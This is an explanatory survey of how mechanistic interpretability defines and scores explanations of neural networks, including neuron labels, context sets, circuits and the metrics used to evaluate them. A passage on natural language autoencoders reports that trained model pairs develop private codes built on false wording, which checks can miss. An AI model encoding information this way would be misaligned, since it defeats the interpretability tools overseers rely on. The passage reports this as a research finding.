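# What Kind of Object an Interpretability Explanation Is, and Why Formal Definitions Disagree

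## What an explanation of a neural network has to specify

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, which sets millions or billions of numbers in the network, but nobody chooses what those numbers end up doing. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every number and still not understand why it answers as it does. Researchers therefore look for something shorter than the full set of numbers. They have offered sentences, collections of example texts, vectors, wiring diagrams and small algorithms, and they call all of these explanations.

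Researchers have not agreed on what "explanation" means. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what explaining should achieve. These figures are rough, since the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand, but the gap is too wide for a moderate amount of error to account for it.

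### Inside a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, for each token position. An activation is any number or vector the network computes on a particular input, whereas the weights are the same for every input.

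The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. This running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier components have added, which is why it makes sense to ask what a single component contributed. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, which complicates the bookkeeping somewhat.)

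Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the text so far, and researchers say the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. It then adds a transformed copy of the information at those positions to the current one. An MLP works on each position separately, and its individual elements are the neurons.

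Watching activations reveals only correlations, so researchers intervene to learn what depends on what. They run the model, overwrite an activation midway and let the rest of the computation continue. Ablation overwrites it with zero, an average or a value from another input. Zeros gave noisy results in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the usual average as a baseline, so the paper used averages. An interchange intervention always takes the new value from a run of the same model on a different input. The component then only takes values it would really take, an advantage that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

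### One behaviour, five explanations

Wang and colleagues also introduced the field's most common test case, in which a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". John is the subject and appears twice. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In a sample of 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

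Five explanations of that behaviour might look like this:

- A label, which is a short description of what one part of the network responds to or does: "this head copies the name of the person who receives the object".
- A context set, which collects the texts and token positions at which a part is active: the second "John" in the sentence above, the second "Anna" in "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Anna", and so on.
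- A direction, which is a vector that researchers take to stand for a concept: a particular vector in the residual stream for "John has already appeared".
- A circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's computation: 26 attention heads and the connections between them.
- An algorithm with a mapping: "list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains", plus a function that pairs the variable "repeated name" with the outputs of four particular heads.

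The label, the context set and the direction are illustrations. The circuit and the algorithm come from Wang and colleagues, who claim that the circuit carries out the algorithm. In their account, some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Four others, active at the end of the sentence, shift the attention of the last group of heads away from that name, and the last group copies whichever name it still attends to. Pairing those four heads with a variable makes the correspondence between circuit and algorithm explicit.

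A sentence, a set, a vector, a graph and a program are different types of thing, in the programmer's sense of "type". In a post on the Alignment Forum, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) asked "what type of thing is a mechanistic explanation", and what it means for one to be correct. They asked because anyone who wants a computer to search for explanations has to define the space it will search and the condition under which it has found one. Their own answer, which resembles the algorithm with a mapping, is a small computational graph together with a map from its nodes to nodes of the network, proposed for a stated distribution of inputs. They allow that other answers are possible, and even for this one type they found that three causal tests accept different explanations.

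### The object and the claim

An explanation of a neural network needs both an explanation object and a claim about it. The object might be a vector of several hundred numbers or a subgraph given as a list of 26 attention heads. The explanation can be right or wrong only once the claim states what the object does, for which behaviour, and on which inputs.

Researchers can make claims of very different strength about the same object. For example, "we found the direction for 'John has already appeared'" could mean that the repetition can be read from the activations along that direction, that the network uses this information to choose its answer, or that this is the specific signal that makes the last attention heads attend less to John. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) insists on keeping these claims apart, and cites work in which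 linguistic information could be read from models whose task did not require it.

The field's inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation graph, so any subgraph counts, even a useless one. Wang and colleagues define it as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, which excludes any subgraph that proves not to be responsible. "Feature" is used even less consistently. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This is a good definition, but anyone who calls something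 a feature in this sense needs experimental evidence for both the prediction and the causal relevance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a cleaner distinction by treating finding a subgraph and interpreting it as two phases of work.

Researchers can get even the choice of object wrong. A method that looks for meaningful neurons will tend to find some, but this doesn't show that the network does its work neuron by neuron. Hu and colleagues cite a cautionary example from brain research, in which information about a task can still be read from the population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after researchers exclude every neuron that is individually selective for it. They recommend treating the type of object as a hypothesis in its own right.

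An explanation also has to specify the target behaviour. "GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object" can be measured in several ways, with different results. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only two names. The average gap between their logits was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, but the average probability of the right name among all possible next tokens was only 49%. Mueller and colleagues had the model generate its answer on their own version of the task and recorded 92% correct. An explanation of why "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John" need not explain why the model predicts a name at all. The choice of intervention also changes the target. Mueller and colleagues observe that if the replacement input swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes preferring the indirect object to a random name.

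Specifying the inputs matters just as much. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates English into Spanish and has to pick a grammatical gender for "the doctor". One neuron makes the output masculine. If it responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias, but if it responds to men, the neuron is harmless. The toy training data can't separate these readings because in it every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A sentence such as "the doctor is the man" starts to separate them because the text itself supplies the gender.

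### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to define a mechanistic explanation. Under its definition, such an explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the network itself, which outputs a probability for each possible next token, and not the software around it. This rules out explaining a system's performance by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It also rules out explaining part of what a user would call the behaviour. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, but whether "Mary" appears on the screen depends on how the software picks a token.

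*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to entities that really exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this condition to exclude a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues, which used a hypothesised quantity, the "efficiency" of a circuit, to explain how some networks come to generalise long after memorising their training data. This looks like the weakest of the four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is unclear how to test whether a feature is real. They rely instead on an argument from the philosophy of science that a theory's success with new predictions would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist. In practice, then, the evidence that an explanation is ontic is that its predictions succeed, and the falsifiability condition already requires it to make predictions.

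*Causal-mechanistic* means that the explanation follows a chain of causes step by step, with no unexplained gaps. Correlations fail this condition. Shark attacks may predict ice-cream sales, for example, but neither causes the other. A context set records which texts accompany a unit's activity, and a label may do no more than summarise that record, so neither qualifies by itself. Taken literally, the condition also excludes the 26-head circuit, the best-known in the field. Wang and colleagues traced its attention heads but left the MLPs running, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

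The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), takes *falsifiable* to mean that an explanation should yield testable predictions. A heatmap of where an attention head attends would not meet this criterion without an accompanying prediction. Lee and colleagues, drawing on an earlier critique by Leavitt and Morcos, class such pictures as aids to intuition.

The definition determines which explanations belong to the field, but it does not rank them or settle how exact an explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that the measure of precision is also a choice. They also argue that a network contains one ideal explanation for the others to match, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) assumes there may be no unique explanation.

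### Falsification, composition and comparison

Someone comparing a vector with a circuit gets more help from requirements that apply to all five types of object than from a definition of the field's boundaries.

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. We can test the algorithm with its mapping by running GPT-2 small on the original sentence while giving the four heads the outputs they have on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to". If those outputs carry the repeated name, the model should now favour "John". If it still favours "Mary", that counts against the explanation. Lee and colleagues want explanations to have a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure, and they judge that many current mechanistic interpretations do not meet this standard.

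Composition means that explanations of the parts yield an explanation of the whole. Accurate labels for all 144 of GPT-2 small's heads would not explain how the model arrives at "Mary", because they leave out which head feeds which. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice, where neurons in both halves of a motor-planning area stay active while the animal waits to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each half can restore the other, which a description of either half alone would miss.

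Comparing two explanations means judging whether they are the same, whether they are rivals, or whether one is better. This is feasible when both are of the same type. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues ranks methods for finding circuits on one leaderboard and methods for locating an algorithm's variables on another, each with its own measures, but it does not rank a circuit against a direction. Even when two explanations cover the same subject, comparing them may not settle which is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recall that Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024 explained the same model on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

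## Explanations as text labels

A label is the easiest explanation object to read, and it describes a unit, meaning any part of a network that gives one number per input or per token. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define its purpose precisely. If unit $k$ has activation $f_k(x)$ on input $x$, the label should be a human-readable approximation of the function

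$$x \rightarrow f_k(x)$$

Someone given the label "days of the week" should be able to guess that the unit is active on "Tuesday" and inactive on "pizza".

The earlier label for an attention head in GPT-2 small, "This head copies the name of the person who receives the object", does not fit this definition. An attention head outputs a vector, so a researcher would first have to choose one number to describe, such as the amount the head adds to the logit of "Mary". The label also describes what the head does, while most work on labels has been about what activates a unit.

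### The 2023 pipeline

Researchers used to write labels by hand after looking through examples. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the job at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the small model on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
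2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short label.
3. Give only the label to a second GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some evaluation texts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation. Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding score, which they computed by replacing the real activations in the small model with the simulated ones. This score is 1 if the model's outputs stay the same, and 0 if they change as much as they would with the neuron fixed at its average activation. Computing it took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

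OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Labels for neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. The team also searched that layer for directions that were easy to label, and labels for those directions averaged 0.718, though the search had optimised this same score.

Neurons are usually inactive, so a random sample of texts may contain hardly any activations to predict. The team therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Using this mixture was a reasonable way to save money, and the choice mattered a great deal.

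### What researchers use in 2026

Collecting examples, summarising them and scoring the summary is still the standard method, but researchers now apply it mostly to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built the best-known open version. They give their labelling model 40 short excerpts from across the range of activation strengths, because labels written from the top examples alone fit the weaker activations badly. They also replaced simulation with a yes-or-no question, in which a scoring model uses the label to judge whether the feature is active in a whole passage or on a single marked token. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, this costs about $600 to $700 per 100,000 features, compared with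 $18,700 for simulating token by token.

Other groups have changed the labels themselves. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) gives each of those things a separate label and revises it against the neuron's real activations. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B. The revisions improved the correlation by roughly 0.05 to 0.10.

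*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does not need example texts after training. It adds a feature's direction to a language model's activations and trains the model to write the label. For features that already had well-supported labels, its best version agreed with the existing label 56% of the time, while a small model reading from a late layer agreed about 4% of the time. The existing labels came from top-activating examples, so full agreement would have reproduced the older method's mistakes as well.

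### Decoding activations directly into text

A related family of methods translates whole activation vectors into text. Some of these systems answer questions about a vector, but their developers can train them only on cases where they already know what the vector encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a few paragraphs, and the reconstructor has to recover the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the distance between $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The reported score is the fraction of variance explained,

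$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The team first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then brought the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An NLA describes everything at one token of one input, so its output is not a label in the sense defined above, which covers one unit on every input. The output can still be informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to Claude's activation. This changed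 the rhyme as intended in about half the attempts.

The texts also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA generated the name of a source that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust recurring themes over specific details. They tried to use the reconstructor to identify false statements by deleting one statement at a time. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

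The objective rewards text from which the reconstructor can recover the vector, whether or not the text is true. In a synthetic setting where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that jointly trained pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. But these changes can leave false claims intact, so the check could miss a code that depends on them.

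It is also unclear whether training makes the false statements more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the standard recipe adds unsupported details as training goes on, even though the texts also become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Tests with known answers are more convincing than reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses tests where the answer is known, such as the age group of a blog's author, to see whether an NLA can reveal knowledge that the model does not state when asked.

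### Turning a sentence into a set

None of these methods settles which inputs a label is true of. For example, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 themselves, or the phrase "the year before 2002". Many automatic labels are far vaguer. More than 30% of those by Bills and colleagues contain the words "related to". One label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might or might not cover lasagne. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and there is no way to tell whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

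Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made such labels testable by treating the meaning of a label $E$ as a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$. The label is correct for neuron $a$ on a test set $Q$ if, for every string $q$ in $Q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad q \in [\![E]\!]$$

A label can then be wrong in two ways. In a Type I error, the neuron is inactive on a string in the set, such as "2001". In a Type II error, the neuron is active on a string outside the set, such as "pizza". The full set is usually infinite, so the researchers test a finite sample. Someone still has to choose the sample, but others can now inspect and dispute that choice.

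They tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the 2023 pipeline's best results. To find Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and place them in sentences. In a manual check, over 95% of these sentences were valid. To find Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

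The neurons were active on 64% of the strings their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.56, compared with 0 for randomly assigned labels. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

A label can score above 0.8 and still be this bad because the original score used only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but only a text containing "2001" can reveal this, and it would have to be among the five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that happening is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues avoid the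 problem by deliberately testing strings from the whole set.

They also tested whether the model uses what the neuron responds to. For example, a model that correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" processes that prompt with the neuron's activation replaced by its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year for this task, the answer should become 2001. They ran these interchange interventions on groups of neurons of various sizes, for labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their label scores worked about as well as choosing them at random, though number neurons did somewhat better. It worked much better to choose neurons whose activations tracked the relevant tokens. No single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

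This last result is evidence against the claim that the neuron controls the answer, but a label such as "this neuron responds to years" could still be true. A neuron could respond to years perfectly and still be one of hundreds that jointly represent the year, in which case replacing it alone would have no visible effect.

### Scoring a label with NeuronEval

F1 is one of many scores in use, and papers often choose one without giving a reason. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies fit a common framework, which they call NeuronEval. It needs a set of test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and two lists of numbers:

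- The activation vector $a_k$ holds the unit's activation on each input.
- The concept vector $c_t$ holds, for each input, the probability that label $t$ applies to it. The numbers can come from human raters, an annotated dataset or a language model.

A score is then any function of the two vectors. For the simplest scores, a function $B$ first turns both into zeros and ones, by counting, for example, the top 5% of activations as active. Three counts are then enough. Let $n_{\text{unit}}$ be the number of inputs on which the unit is active, $n_{\text{label}}$ the number to which the label applies, and $n_{\text{both}}$ the number where both are true, which is the dot product of the two binary vectors. This gives

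$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{unit}}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{label}}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{unit}} + n_{\text{label}} - n_{\text{both}}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs where both hold by the number where at least one does. The label is still vague, though, because whoever fills in the concept vector decides what the label means.

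Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scores with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. The six test pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron's activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
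| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU identifies "pet" as the right label. Recall gives "animal" the same score as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat". This is a problem for a common kind of human evaluation, in which people look at a unit's top examples and judge whether the label fits them. It measures only recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

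The researchers turned the example into two general tests. The missing-labels test starts from a correct concept vector and changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A metric passes a test only if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. This must hold both for units in real vision and language models and for idealised units.

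Only five of the 18 metrics pass: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so they count as one metric when comparing labels.

Most of the failures happen because units are rarely active. If a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 inputs and a label covers those ten plus ten wrong ones, the label's accuracy (the share of inputs on which label and unit agree) is still 99.99%, but its IoU drops to 0.5. Correlation passes on an ordinary sample but fails on the mixture of top and random examples that Bills and colleagues used. On that mixture, adding wrong labels lowered the score for only about 60% of real units.

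A metric that passes both tests can still miss a wrong label, because the test inputs may not include a case that exposes the mistake. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the label "Tom" gets a perfect score from any metric. In an informal check of that project's labels, about half were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

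An accurate label does not necessarily distinguish a unit from its neighbours. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of the features. Some current evaluations therefore score distinctiveness separately from accuracy. For example, *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a label's "purity", which is how well it picks out one feature from unrelated activations.

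### What triggers a unit and what the unit does

All of this concerns labels for what triggers a unit. A label can instead describe what the unit does to the output. For this, Oikarinen and colleagues use a different function,

$$z \rightarrow f^{\,l+1:L}\big(z,\; f_{\neg k}(x)\big)$$

where $z$ is a value the researcher assigns to the unit, $f_{\neg k}(x)$ stands for the other activations in its layer, and $f^{\,l+1:L}$ is the rest of the network. They leave the evaluation of such labels to future work but consider them equally important. OpenAI's announcement shows why with a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the label "full stops" would be correct in both cases.

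The two labels can look unrelated. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Both labels are right, and together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The war label would still mislead someone who wanted to detect text about war, as the business label would mislead someone who wanted the model to write about business.

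Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from top-activating texts with labels written from the tokens a feature promotes. They had two tests:

- For the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation.
- For the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, and do the same with two random features. A language model then has to pick out which of the three sets of texts fits the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

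Labels did better on the test that matched their source. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labels from top-activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time, against 71% for labels from promoted tokens. For one group of Gemma 2 features, labels from top-activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, against 57% for labels from promoted tokens. Combining both sources generally worked best on both tests. However, the input test is lenient. The label "dog" would pass it for the pets neuron, and the test resembles a metric that failed the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues.

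Paulo and colleagues found the same split in a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, though no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Across features, they found a slight negative correlation between how well a feature's trigger label predicted its activations and how well its effect label described the output. A low score for a trigger label may therefore mean only that the feature is easier to describe by its effects.

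Amplification is also limited as evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes features that predict sentiment, features that can steer the sentiment of the model's output, and features that the model uses to judge sentiment. Forcing a feature to an unusually high value can show that it steers the model, but not that the model relies on it at normal values.

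### What would refute a label

No observation can refute the label "words related to war" as it stands, because anyone defending it can widen or narrow "related" to fit. Before the label can be tested, its author has to specify which strings it covers, how high an activation must be to count as active, what kind of text the label applies to, and whether it describes what triggers the activation or the activation's effects.

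After that, a strict trigger label is easy to refute. If a neuron is labelled as active on all and only the days of the week, one "Thursday" that doesn't activate it is enough. Almost no label would meet this standard, so researchers usually claim only that the label fits well enough. That claim can be refuted only if they name the metric and the passing score before looking at the results, and the metric should penalise labels that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad.

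The test texts should include the cases most likely to show that the label is wrong. For "Tom", these are sentences with "Tom" but no "Hello". For "pet", they are texts about wolves as well as flamingos, and hamsters as well as dogs. Texts that the labelling model was given are of little use, since it wrote the label to fit them.

An effect label fails if amplifying the unit does not produce the described change more often than amplifying random units by a comparable amount. The appropriate test of whether the model uses the unit to carry particular information is an interchange intervention, as in the example with the years. Failing either test does not refute the trigger label, because a neuron can respond to every day of the week without noticeably affecting what the model writes.

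## Explanations as contexts marked at token positions

The activation of a unit in a language model depends on both a text and a position. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, write the activation of feature $i$ as $f_i(x,t)$, where $x$ is the text and $t$ is the position of a token in it. After running the model on a sample of texts $D$, a researcher can choose a threshold $\theta$ and collect the feature's context set,

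$$C = \{(x,t) : x \in D \text{ and } f_i(x,t) > \theta\}$$

together with the activation at each pair. For example, Paulo and colleagues show their labelling model the text "he was over the moon to find", with markers around the idiom and the activations of its three words: 5, 6 and 9.

The set has to include positions because a list of words can't capture a feature that depends on where a token appears. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, describes features that are active at particular positions in a list, whether the list contains numbers, letters or names. They are inactive on the first line, probably because the text isn't recognizable as a list until the second.

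A context set is precise, and anyone with the model can check it by rerunning the same texts. But it covers only those texts and makes no prediction for others. The label "days of the week" makes a prediction for any text, although it is unclear what it predicts for "tomorrow".

### Scoring by sentence and by token

Suppose a feature is active only on the full stop of a sentence that mentions a river. Here are four sentences of ten tokens each, counting the full stop as a token:

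| Sentence | Position of "river" | Position where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| The old river runs past the mill at night. | 3 | 10 |
| The river froze before we could cross it again. | 2 | 10 |
| She left her keys on the kitchen table again. | none | none |
| The train to Leeds was late by an hour. | none | none |

The label "mentions of rivers" has an intersection over union of 1 when scored by sentence, because it covers the first two sentences and the feature is active in exactly those two. The same label gets 0 when scored by token, because it covers two positions and the feature is active at two others. The label "full stops that end a sentence about a river" would get 1 either way.

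Real models do something similar. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that activations at a full stop contain summary information about the preceding sentence. It also cites Geva and colleagues, who found that information about a multi-token name gathers at its last token.

Scoring by sentence requires one number per text. Ma and colleagues take the maximum,

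$$a_i(x) = \max_t f_i(x,t)$$

which makes the length of the text and repetitions of the same word matter less. Der and colleagues add up the activations instead, because they found that the maximum was much worse at picking out features for the general character of a text. The choice can reverse a ranking. A feature with a single activation of 8 beats one with an activation of 1 at each of twenty tokens if we take the maximum, but loses if we take the sum.

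Paulo and colleagues score labels both ways, and the scores sometimes differ sharply. They labelled one feature "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". When the scoring model judged marked tokens, such as "is needed" in "This is needed because", its accuracy was 0.90. When it judged whole excerpts without marks, its accuracy was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The label hardly helps with choosing between excerpts because so many English sentences contain a linking verb. The river label should have the opposite problem, helping more with whole excerpts than with marked tokens.

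Even the marked-token test is easier than predicting positions from scratch. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on it, but only 0.19 when a simulator had to predict which parts of the address activated the feature.

### Choices that change the set

The window is the text around an active token that a person or labelling model sees. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares methods that use windows of up to 32 or 64 tokens, while *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses only five tokens on either side of the active one. With the shorter window, the two river examples become "past the mill at night." and "we could cross it again.", each followed by the start of the next sentence. Neither excerpt mentions a river, so a sensible person would label the feature "full stops".

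Paulo and colleagues found that small changes to the window made little difference to the typical label's score. However, the window should matter most for features that depend on longer contexts. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to work badly for these features and left them for future work.

A feature's context set also depends on the corpus and on how much text the model processes at once. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens in pieces of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in each layer of a large SAE were never active. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, this fell to 5%. With a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, it was 1% even at 256 tokens. A feature with an empty context set may therefore still be active on other texts or in longer pieces.

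Changing the corpus can also change what a unit seems to mean. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning of this. It found that in BERT, an early language model from Google, a neuron or combination of neurons could appear to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The paper traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of common text corpora, which contain only a small part of the possible sentences in English. If every text in a dataset is a question about history, for example, the top examples for almost any neuron will have something in common.

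Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored about equally well with two corpora. This is somewhat reassuring about the method, but it doesn't rule out the illusion, because a label can fit the corpus it came from and fail on another.

The threshold determines which activations count. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B whose label is about climate change and which is active on 96.67% of all tokens. With a threshold of zero, its context set is nearly the whole corpus.

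A high threshold also has a drawback, because it can miss most of the tokens that show a concept even when it finds the right inputs. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each token aligned with directions that stand for concepts. In one image dataset, where each token is a patch of an image, people had marked the patches that showed each concept. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the marked patches scored higher than 98% of the patches from images without the concept. But most images that contained the concept had at least one patch that did. Using only the highest-scoring tokens also helped detection in text, with an F1 of 0.45 on a dataset of emotions, compared with 0.28 for averaging over all tokens.

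Most features are active too often for anyone to read every example, so researchers take a sample. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or shield. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 on marked tokens and from 0.74 to 0.93 on whole excerpts.

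For another feature, sampling from the whole range produced a worse label. The top examples gave a label about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which did little better than guessing. Neither sampling method is reliable in general, and a label is hard to assess without knowing which one its author used.

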